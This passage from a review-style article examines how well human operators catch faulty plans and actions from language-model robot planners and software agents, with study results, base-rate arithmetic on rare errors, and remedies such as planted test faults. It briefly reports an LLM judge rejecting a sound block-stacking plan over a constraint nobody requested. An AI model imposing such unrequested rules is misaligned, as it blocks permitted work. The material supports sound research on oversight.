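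Later experiments with real robots have repeated only part of the 2016 result. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reported that 12 of 14 people followed a robot to a more distant, unfamiliar exit when a smoke alarm went off. The robot had made no earlier mistake, so the experiment supports the finding that people follow robots, but not the finding that they still do so after seeing one fail. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found closely matching exit choices and levels of trust, which makes it less likely that simulation alone explains the conflicting results. Wagner says the group's physical tests of its earlier simulation findings had "mixed results".

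The participants were also evacuees, who had to choose a direction within seconds. An operator at an approval gate has more time, and one watching the robot has a stop button. The experiments apply most directly to the colleague at the grinder, who has not seen the plan and may assume that a robot driving steadily past is doing what it should.

### Plausible plans from software agents

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested trust in written plans more directly. Its 248 participants worked with a language-model agent, which was software rather than a robot, that wrote a plan and then carried it out. The study used six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a trip. Three of the six initial plans were faulty.

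Some people could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it as written. Separately, some could approve or change each action as the agent worked, while the agent ran by itself for the others. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, 3% to 21% distrusted each faulty plan and 3% to 19% distrusted each sound one, depending on the task and on whether they could approve the actions. Averaged over the three tasks of each type, the rate was about 13% for both. Their trust was therefore almost unrelated to whether the plan was correct, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

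Some of that trust was reasonable. The researchers rated the credit-card plan as faulty, but the agent still got the correct result 78% of the time when it carried out the plan by itself. The currency plan is a better test of misplaced trust because it never worked unless someone edited it. It put two exchanges into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so one exchange was skipped. Participants had learned about the format in a tutorial, but 80% to 89% of those who could not edit the plan trusted it. The fault resembles a violated precondition in a robot plan, such as opening a door with a full gripper. In both cases the written step seems fine, and people will notice the problem only if they keep the machine's limits in mind.

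Editing the currency plan raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%, but editing made plans that were already good worse on average. The alarm task came out right 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it. Approving each action was more useful for the trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. When people could not edit the plan, approving actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Neither editing nor approval improved the match between trust and correctness overall, and both increased workload.

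The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and mistakes cost participants at most a bonus of a few pence. Newer planners make fewer errors, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Someone supervising a real robot arm might also look more carefully. The 2026 SHRIMP experiment is the closest comparison among language-model-driven robots, but it measured users' sense of control and their results, not whether they would rely on a faulty plan.

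### Why rare errors make checking feel pointless

As a planner improves, a smaller share of the operator's rejections are right, even if the operator is just as careful. Suppose an operator rejects 80% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. If 200 of every 1,000 plans are faulty, the operator rejects 160 of those and 80 of the 800 sound ones, so 160 of 240 rejections are right. If only 10 plans are faulty, the operator rejects 8 of them and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so only 8 of 107 rejections are right.

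In general, if f is the share of plans that are faulty, c the catch rate and a the false alarm rate:

share of rejections that are right = c × f / (c × f + a × (1 − f))

| Faulty plans per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Sound plans rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |

The operator learns from experience that the robot is nearly always right when they disagree with it. If each rejection takes two minutes to resolve, the operator spends three minutes on rejections for every faulty plan they catch in the first row of the table, and 27 minutes in the last. With 10 faulty plans per 1,000, the operator would have to cut their false alarm rate from 10% to 0.8% for half of their rejections to be right.

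Approving every plan can produce more correct decisions than checking carefully. If 10 of every 1,000 plans are faulty, the careful operator makes the right decision on 899, while an operator who approves them all without reading is right on 990. A manager who scored operators by their share of correct decisions would reward the one who had stopped checking. That operator also gets little feedback, because at 20 plans a day a faulty one arrives about once a week, and many faults do no visible harm.

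Counting decisions this way treats a needless rejection and a solvent fire as equally bad. Checking prevents 8 faults but causes 99 needless rejections, so, leaving aside the time spent reading, it is worthwhile if a fault is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless rejection. A spanner in the wrong tray probably isn't that bad, but an open can of solvent next to a grinder easily is. An operator with limited time should therefore concentrate on the steps that could do serious harm.

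The table also assumes that the catch rate stays at 80%, which is optimistic. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage. After many images without a target, they stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there". If the same tendency lowered the catch rate to 50%, the operator would miss five of the 10 faulty plans instead of two.

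Fading vigilance is a separate problem. People watching a monotonous display usually become worse at detecting problems, often within the first half hour. This affects an operator watching an arm more than one reading plans at intervals, because an arm can go wrong at any moment and the evidence may be visible for only a second. The Royal Majesty's crew failed to notice a growing error over 24 hours. Operators can take breaks or swap with someone else, but a lone operator can take a break only if the robot stops too.

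### The cost of trusting too little

The 99 needless rejections in the last row of the table would take more than three hours to resolve at two minutes each. They can also be dangerous. If the operator stops a robot halfway to the cabinet, the can of solvent stays in the middle of the room. A sudden stop may also spill the solvent if the lid is off. Someone who walks over to investigate may enter the arm's reach just as the robot resumes. Taking over by remote control is risky too. One of Hasegawa and colleagues' operators made two robots collide this way after a successful repair.

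Changing a sound plan can introduce a fault, as participants in He and colleagues' study did with the alarm task. A workshop operator who distrusts the robot's detour to open the cabinet might delete it as unnecessary. The robot would then reach the cabinet with its only gripper full and be unable to open the door.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If the workshop robot halts every time someone walks past at a safe distance, people may start to ignore its warnings or look for a way round the scanner. They would then have less protection when a colleague really was in the way.

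When operators stop using a robot, people have to do its work. That may be safer if the robot is bad at the job, but not if it is better than they are. Ullrich and colleagues note that distrust of robots that outperform people can lead to unnecessary losses and risks. For example, a worker who carries solvent past a grinder by hand faces a danger that the robot could have spared them. This harm is also easy to overlook, because an accident during manual work doesn't appear in the robot's records.

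Over-trust can turn into under-trust after one bad experience. According to He and colleagues, trust in a plausible system may fall sharply once users discover that it has been wrong. Ullrich and colleagues describe how people can come to regard a machine as useless in general after it fails at a task it was never built for. If the robot drops a can in the workshop, the operator has reason to doubt the gripper with that kind of can, but not to reject the planner's order of steps, which may have been correct. To keep operators from losing trust in the whole robot, its display should show which part failed and which other tasks depend on that part.

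An operator can have a high false alarm rate without trusting the robot too little. It is reasonable to question ten sound plans to stop one solvent fire. The operator trusts the robot too little if they are just as suspicious of plans that only involve spanners, or if they keep rejecting plans after checking the containers and finding that the robot matched them correctly.

### Which remedies work

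A confidence display is easy to add, but it helps only if the stated confidence matches how often the planner is right. In Pathak and Krishna's models, stated confidence was a poor guide to how often the models were right. Even a well-calibrated planner can be confident about a mislabelled bottle. In their review, He and colleagues cite researchers who tested confidence scores and concluded that calibrating trust was not enough to improve people's decisions. People also need to know something the system does not, such as what a colleague at a side bench is doing.

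A review by He and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some settings and under-reliance in others, but not consistently. It also cites fact-checking research in which convincing explanations from language models led people to rely on wrong answers. Operators would probably gain more from evidence they can compare with the room, such as a close-up of a bottle's label, than from a paragraph on why the robot chose that bottle. However, a close-up takes a moment longer to examine and works only if the label faces the camera.

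Forced checks make the operator act before the robot continues. The action-by-action approval studied by He and colleagues was one such check. It improved results on the trip task but didn't make trust more accurate overall, and people found the work more demanding. Operators can also start pressing an "approve" button out of habit. A question such as "Which of these two containers holds the solvent?" requires them to look, but asking it before every movement would take up much of the time the robot is supposed to save. The delay is easier to justify for the few steps that involve dangerous materials.

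The evidence that warnings prevent over-trust is weak. In a study by Robinette and colleagues, volunteers followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a general awareness of over-reliance, but this may not change what an operator does in a hurry either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". People did question the robot when it made an obvious error in front of them, so a signal at the moment of failure may well work better than an earlier warning, although the robot can signal only the faults it detects.

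Training has to do more than make people familiar with the system. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants with more experience of language models trusted the agent more but were no better at telling sound plans from faulty ones. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out a task correctly. In the cat-feeding experiment, a demonstration of the robot's skill had little lasting effect compared with people's own experience. Both results support using practice rather than instruction. Trainees could judge plans with known faults, including wrong object matches, and find out straight away which faults they had missed. The main drawbacks are that realistic cases take time to prepare and the training must be repeated when the planner changes.

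Planted test errors continue that practice during normal work. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose a workshop has 1,000 real plans, 10 of them faulty, and adds 40 more faulty plans as tests. With the same catch and false alarm rates as before, the operator rejects 139 plans and is right about 40 of them. That is 29% instead of 7%, so checking finds a fault often enough to seem worthwhile. The workshop can also use the planted plans to estimate the operator's catch rate, though with only 40 of them the estimate could be off by about 12 percentage points.

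The operator has to read 4% more plans, and the software must ensure that a planted plan never reaches the arm, even if the operator approves it. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. If they all involve a missing lid, operators will learn to look for lids, and a high score will not mean that they would notice a mislabelled bottle.

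## How often people catch a faulty plan or action

A workshop can estimate how many faults its operators catch by planting test errors. Researchers have run similar tests in laboratories and online, although few combined a language-model planner with a real robot. Catch rates matter for many AI systems already in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 such systems, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate their work.

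In a good test, people have to tell faulty plans or actions from sound ones. The test should also report both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, because someone who rejects everything catches every fault. Most experiments with language-model-driven robots don't meet these conditions. In HAMMR's trials, nobody judged faulty plans. The SHRIMP experiment measured task completion, which seeing and editing the plan did not improve.

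### Reading a written plan

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that most closely resembles an approval gate. Thirty online participants read plans for an imaginary robot with two grippers that carries balls between rooms. They accepted or rejected each plan, with a bonus for correct decisions. A faulty plan either violated a precondition, for example by moving the robot out of a room it was not in, or left a ball in the wrong place.

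Each person judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner, a search program whose plans were always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong.

| Planner | Plans judged correctly (average, of 2) |
|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 |
| Language model | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 |
| Language model with revision | 1.38 |

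The classical planner made no errors, so every wrong decision about its plans was a false alarm. That gives a false alarm rate of (2 − 1.76) / 2, or 12%. For the language model without extras, each person saw one sound plan and one faulty one, so:

average correct = catch rate + (1 − false alarm rate)

Chen and colleagues don't report the catch rate and false alarm rate separately, but if the false alarm rate was again 12%, the catch rate was 64%. People trusted the language model less than the classical planner (3.97 against 5.68 on a 7-point scale), so they may have rejected more of its sound plans. A false alarm rate of 20% and a catch rate of 72% would give the same average.

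The improvement with explanations was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that explanations help people find faults. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and participants read them before judging the plans. Each explanation stated whether the plan was right and, if it was wrong, gave the reason, such as a ball that the robot had failed to move. Participants could have judged both plans correctly by following the explanations, but they went against them about one time in eight. A real planner's explanation could also be wrong, as in the RoboCritics tests.

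In the revision condition, participants chose one of two steps, the language model rewrote the plan from there, and participants then judged the new version. The drop from 1.52 to 1.38 was not significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan and so checked it less critically. If so, an operator who has just asked for the lid to go on earlier is poorly placed to review the result.

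These tasks were easier than the workshop's in one respect, because the text gave the true position of every ball and a careful reader therefore had enough information to find the fault. The workshop plan does not show that the system has matched "the solvent" to the coolant bottle.

### Watching the plan before the robot moves

*PerceptTwin*, by Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), tests whether a simulation helps people predict if a plan will work. Most simulators need someone to build a virtual copy of the room. PerceptTwin builds one from the robot's own map:

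1. The robot scans the room and makes a map that holds a description, photographs and a point cloud for each object.
2. Software generates a 3D model of each object from the photographs, or picks a similar model from a database.
3. It places each model at the position of the object's point cloud.
4. A language model selects the skills that apply to each object, such as opening a fridge or picking up a mug.
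5. The simulator runs the plan and reports an error if a skill's precondition is not met.

A scene with about 30 objects took roughly an hour with generated models and five minutes with models from the database. The experiment used generated models because they look more like the real objects. In a workshop, a colleague could bring in another container or start the grinder during the hour it takes to prepare the preview.

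The 93 participants predicted whether plans would succeed. Some predictions followed a video of the simulated run. For comparison, others followed a video of the room's point cloud, which did not show the plan being carried out. Everyone also saw a picture of the scene. In two of the five questions, every skill would run, but the blocks might end up in the wrong order. In the other three, the plan would fail partway through. In one of these, a one-armed robot tried to open a fridge while holding a mug, much like the workshop robot that arrives at the cabinet with a full gripper.

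Accuracy rose by up to 18% with the simulation on plans that failed partway. The researchers think people read "pick up" as an action by someone with two hands, and so overlook that the gripper is already full. The improvement on the two outcome questions was not significant.

Part of the gain may come from reading error messages, which the simulation could display when a skill failed, rather than from watching the simulation. All three plans in the group that improved were faulty, so accuracy on them would also have risen if the simulation had just made people more inclined to answer "this will fail". Only one of the five plans in the experiment was sound, which is too few to give a useful false alarm rate.

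The simulator also updates its picture only when a skill moves an object. When a skill changes an object's state, such as by slicing a vegetable, only the text record changes. An operator watching the workshop plan would probably see the same solvent can before and after the robot pressed the lid on.

Software can use the same simulation without a person. In PerceptTwin, the planner receives the simulator's error messages, along with the verdict of a second language model, the judge. The judge compares the state of the room before and after the run and labels the plan correct, incorrect or unsafe, with a reason. The planner then tries again, up to five times. Over five tasks with five runs each, success rose as follows:

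| Planner | First plan | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

These are success rates for planners, so they can't be compared directly with the participants' 18%. But they raise doubts about having people look for violated preconditions, since the simulator finds those with fixed rules and can report them straight to the planner. An operator's time would be better spent checking outcomes, where the simulation did not clearly help people.

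The judge can also assess outcomes. The researchers checked its final verdicts by hand and found nearly all of them accurate, but they don't report how many faults it caught along the way. It raised some false alarms. In one block-stacking task, it twice rejected a plan on the grounds that the tower belonged inside a box, though nobody had asked for that. It also depends on the labels in the map. To test a dangerous instruction, the researchers relabelled a plastic toy as a bomb, and the judge treated it as one, so it would also accept coolant mislabelled as "solvent".

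A headset can show a preview of a robot's plan in the real room instead of a virtual one. In *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Gad (2024) had a virtual arm act out a plan for stacking a red cube on a blue one. The virtual arm could not move the real cubes, so the headset showed coloured slabs where the arm would have put them. A text box described each action before the arm performed it, and participants could replay any action. They watched ten runs, seven of them faulty, and marked each as a success or a failure.

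Participants identified 97% of the failures, the highest catch rate of any experiment described here. But only four people took part, and each saw seven faulty runs, so 97% means about one miss in 28. The true catch rate could be little more than 80%. Participants had also seen a successful run beforehand and knew that some of the others would fail. Gad writes that they recognised the successful runs as well, but gives no figure.

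A classical planner produced the plans, and only one of the seven faults was a missing step in the plan itself. In two others, the arm did something different from the text; in two, the gripper opened too early or never closed; and in two, the software had the wrong position for a cube. The high catch rate therefore applies mainly to faults people could see in the arm's movement.

The hardest fault to identify looked like a success. The text named the blue cube, but the arm took the red one and finished with a neat stack in the wrong order. Participants found the fault by replaying the actions and comparing them with the text. In the workshop, a coolant bottle standing upright on the correct shelf would look just as convincing after a similar fault, and an operator who had no reason to suspect a problem might never replay the actions.

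### Predicting a collision

A plan with the right steps can still send the arm into something. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested how well people predict this. A Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms, had to move one arm over a table covered in blocks. The 32 participants judged 14 movements in each of three ways:

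- They watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was about to hit a block.
- They looked at a virtual arm and a point cloud of the blocks on a monitor while the real arm stayed still.
- They looked at a virtual arm over the real table through a HoloLens, again while the real arm stayed still.

Accuracy alone doesn't separate people who can recognise a collision from people who call everything a collision. Rosen and colleagues therefore also calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

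d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, however often they answer "collision". The last column of the table shows what each average d′ would mean for a person equally prone to both kinds of mistake.

| Display | Accuracy | d′ | Equivalent catch rate and false alarm rate |
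|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm with stop button | 60% | 0.82 | 66% and 34% |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 68% and 32% |
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 81% and 19% |

The measured accuracies are lower than these equivalents, which is what happens when people lean towards one answer.

The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, while the monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm. People were also faster with the headset than with the monitor. They took 11.95 seconds per movement instead of 19.39, a saving of 38%. (The paper gives the reduction as 62%, which is the headset time as a share of the monitor time.)

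The comparison between headset and monitor is fair because the researchers alternated their order. The stop-button condition always came first, and everyone saw the same 14 movements in each condition, so practice may explain some of the difference between it and the other two. Even so, 60% is a poor result for people whose only task was to watch one arm with a finger on the button. This result supports checking movements before they start.

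At 12 seconds a movement, an operator using the headset would need almost a minute and a half to check the seven-step workshop plan if each step were a single movement, and most steps contain several. The operator might still miss about one collision in five. The software in SHRIMP and RoboCritics can check for collisions without taking up anyone's time, as long as its model of the scene includes every object. A person looking through a headset can also see objects that the detector missed.

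### Noticing an error while the robot works

Once the arm is moving, speed matters as well as accuracy. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, measured how long it took for a robot to learn of its mistakes from the person beside it. Their 28 participants worked with a real arm on two tasks. In the first, they built a bench from pipes that they asked the arm to pass them. In the second, they told the arm which items to pack in which box. The researchers programmed two errors into each task:

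- **Assembly:** the arm failed to grasp a pipe, and it picked up the wrong pipe.
- **Packing:** it put a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies, and it stopped for seven seconds while holding some earbuds.

Half of the participants had to report errors aloud, in their own words. For the other half, software also monitored their faces and voices for reactions. If it detected a possible reaction while the arm was moving or within three seconds afterwards, it paused the arm and prompted them with a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"

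With spoken reports alone, the average delay between an error and its detection was 11.22 seconds in the assembly task and 6.74 seconds in the packing task. Reading people's reactions cut the delays to 8.98 and 4.78 seconds. Some of the improvement came from participants speaking up sooner when the robot asked them questions.

These delays are much longer than the 1.5 seconds assumed earlier for an operator with an emergency button, partly because they include speech recognition time, people had to look properly at a pipe to see that it was wrong, and nobody was in danger. But the workshop errors are of a similar kind. At 1 m per second, a robot carrying the coolant reaches the cabinet 4 m away in four seconds, before the average participant in the packing task would have spoken.

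Both systems detected every counted error in the assembly task. In the packing task, they detected 91.7% with spoken reports and 100% with the added software. The researchers counted only errors that participants later said they had noticed, and excluded anyone who had noticed none. The percentages therefore leave out overlooked errors, such as nuts in the wrong box, and don't measure how often people catch errors.

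The interviews suggest why people may not report errors they notice. One participant had not planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong. A question from the robot overcame both participants' reluctance. Such a question would not help with an error the person had missed, because the robot would have no reaction to detect.

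Stiber and colleagues do not report how often the software paused the arm unnecessarily. Participants generally liked the extra questions and took them as a sign that the robot was paying attention to its work. They might like the questions less after a full day of them, or if the gripper was holding an open can during each pause.

Software that monitors a robot in place of a person can react much faster. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that takes about 0.2 seconds to analyse each short stretch of a task. In 40 trials with a real robot packing reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures and raised no false alarms. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be from about 60% to 96%. The robot recovered by itself from 13 of the 15 detected failures. A monitor like this suits repeated tasks with a limited set of possible failures, but a person can recognise failures that nobody anticipated.

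### When faults are rare

Half of the language model's plans were faulty in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 70% in Gad's and 80% in PerceptTwin's. People who see faults this often have good reason to keep checking, but an operator with a good planner does not, as the arithmetic on rare errors showed.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a situation closer to this one, although their participants inspected circuit boards instead of reading plans. The 42 students spent about 90 minutes searching 320 images for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the other half double-checked images on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot was real and moved over a set of boards, but it did not actually inspect them.

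The robot marked the first 240 images perfectly but missed five defects in the last 80. People who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of these defects (66%), while those who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the same five (about 85%).

The two groups did not differ in how long they searched or how much of each image they uncovered. Both felt responsible for the task and reported putting in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues conclude that people working with the robot probably looked at the defects without taking them in. This makes it hard to measure how carefully operators check. A workshop could record that its operator opened every step of a plan and spent 20 seconds on each, and still not know whether the operator had thought about any of them.

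These results can be put into the earlier formula for whether an automatic check is still worthwhile if it makes people less attentive. People caught 85% of defects alone and 66% when checking after the robot, so the robot has to detect more than roughly 55% of the defects for the two together to miss fewer than a person alone. This robot marked 95% of them. Although it made people less attentive, the team missed fewer than two of the 96 defects if people left its correct marks in place, while people working alone missed about 19.

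The balance could be less favourable for robot plans. The five missed defects were of the same kinds as the ones the robot had marked, so people knew what to look for. Software that checks plans removes the obvious faults and leaves those that are hard to see in the text, which would lower c₂ further. The result is also based on only five defects and on students in a single session.

An experiment with software agents suggests that attention can fade within minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent, a language model that writes programs. Some of its work contained silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

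The numbers are small, and the paper calls this evidence suggestive. "Resolved" is also a stricter standard than "noticed", so the catch rate may have been higher. But if the pattern holds for robots, it weakens the case for planting faults to keep operators alert. The earlier example had 40 planted faults among 1,000 real plans, or about one in 25. An operator who is more careful only for the next plan or two would spend most of the day at their usual level of attention, which the planted faults would still measure.

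*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes what is probably the same experiment, with 36 participants, and attributes the misses to people running general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. In the workshop, a general check would be reading the plan from top to bottom and finding that it sounds sensible. It is more useful for the operator to think of a specific way the plan could go wrong, such as a mix-up between two similar containers, and look for the evidence that would settle it, which in this case is on the bottle's label.

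### Confident operators and busy ones

Operators' confidence is a poor guide to how often they catch faults. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident after missing a silent defect, and seeing the outcome of earlier rounds did not correct this. Participants who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more often without typing, but physiological measurements did not reliably show who was paying attention.

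In the experiment in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, participants asked a robot to hand them objects, some of which were outside its field of view. Without a display, 66% of their requests were for objects the robot could see. The share was 95% when virtual blocks on the table marked the edges of its view. Participants made far fewer mistakes with the blocks, but their average confidence barely changed, from 5.73 to 5.85. These mistakes were the participants' own, so the figures don't measure how often people catch a robot's faults, but they do show that a display can prevent an error before there is a plan to check.

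Nearly all of these experiments gave people a single task, but real operators often work under different conditions. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention, describes two common ways of supervising robots remotely. Operators either watch camera feeds for long periods or do other work until they receive an alert. Both are harder than judging a plan in a quiet room, because watching feeds is monotonous and responding to an alert requires the operator to work out what has happened while the robot waits.

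In Stiber and colleagues' study, people took longer to report errors in the assembly task, where they were busy building, than in the packing task, where they mostly watched. Divided attention may explain this, but the researchers did not test the difference, and the errors in the two tasks were not the same.

In the search-and-rescue experiment by Qu and colleagues, participants walked through a cluttered room, solved word puzzles and kept track of a robot dog at the same time. At the first pause, 13 of 15 people with AR glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of 15 who carried a phone. The glasses did not help people notice hazards, but those who wore them felt slightly more confident that they would spot an unexpected change (3.0 against 2.5 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance). The researchers planted hazards in the room but no faults in the robot's behaviour,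 so the experiment can't show whether a busy person would notice the robot heading for the wrong place.

### What researchers have measured

The table includes He and colleagues' experiment with software agents because it is the only one in which the same people judged both faulty and sound plans and results for both are available. A plan counts as caught if people said they distrusted it. RoboMonitor, which involves no human judgement, is included for comparison.

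| Study | Display | Error type | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Written plan | Violated precondition or missed goal | About 64% (estimate) | 12% (classical planner) | Online, 30 people, half of the language model's plans faulty |
| He and colleagues | Written plan | Faulty plans for everyday tasks | About 13% | About 13% | Online, software agent, 127 people who could not edit plans |
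| *PerceptTwin* | Simulated run | Violated precondition; wrong outcome | Accuracy up to 18% higher for preconditions; no significant gain for outcomes | Not reported | 93 people, 4 of 5 plans faulty |
| Gad | Virtual arm in headset, with replay | Mostly faults visible in the movement | 97% | Not reported | 4 people, 7 of 10 runs faulty |
| Rosen and colleagues | Headset, monitor or real arm | Collision | Accuracy of 76%, 66% and 60% | Not reported separately | Laboratory, 32 people |
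| Stiber and colleagues | Real arm | Wrong object or place, failed grasp, pause | Not measured (errors that nobody noticed don't count) | Not reported | Laboratory, 28 people |
| Cymek and colleagues | Images with a robot's marks | Defects the robot missed | 66%, against 85% alone | Not reported | 42 students, rare misses, 90 minutes |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Coding agent's work | Silent defect | 50% after a visible failure, 9% after a correct task in between (resolved) | Not reported | Software agent, 35 tasks with a silent defect |
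| *RoboMonitor* | None (automatic) | Execution failure | 83% | None observed | Real robot, 40 trials |

The catch rates range from 9% to 97%. Differences between the tasks explain much of that range, so a workshop can't apply a figure from this table to its own operators. People did best when they expected faults and could see them in a movement, and worst when a written plan sounded reasonable or software appeared to work.

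Even if people caught every faulty plan at an approval gate, execution errors would remain. In He and colleagues' experiment, 717 tasks had a plan with the top quality rating, but the agent still produced the wrong result in 235 of them.

None of these experiments reported both rates for people supervising a real robot as it carried out a language model's plans with planted faults. In particular, researchers have not tested whether operators catch wrong-object errors, such as a marker labelled "solvent" over the coolant bottle, or how often a marker misaligned by a few centimetres makes them reject a correct match.

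Rare planning errors are also untested, partly because studying them takes so much operator time. To estimate a catch rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 100 faulty plans. If 1% of plans are faulty, people have to read 10,000 plans. At 20 plans a day, that would take one operator 500 working days, or 50 operators two working weeks. Planting more faults would shorten the experiment, but it would no longer test how well people catch rare ones.

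Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public who took part in a single session, and none approved plans for several robots at once. No study compared the same operators with and without automatic plan checks, a comparison a workshop would need before relying on both operators and checks.
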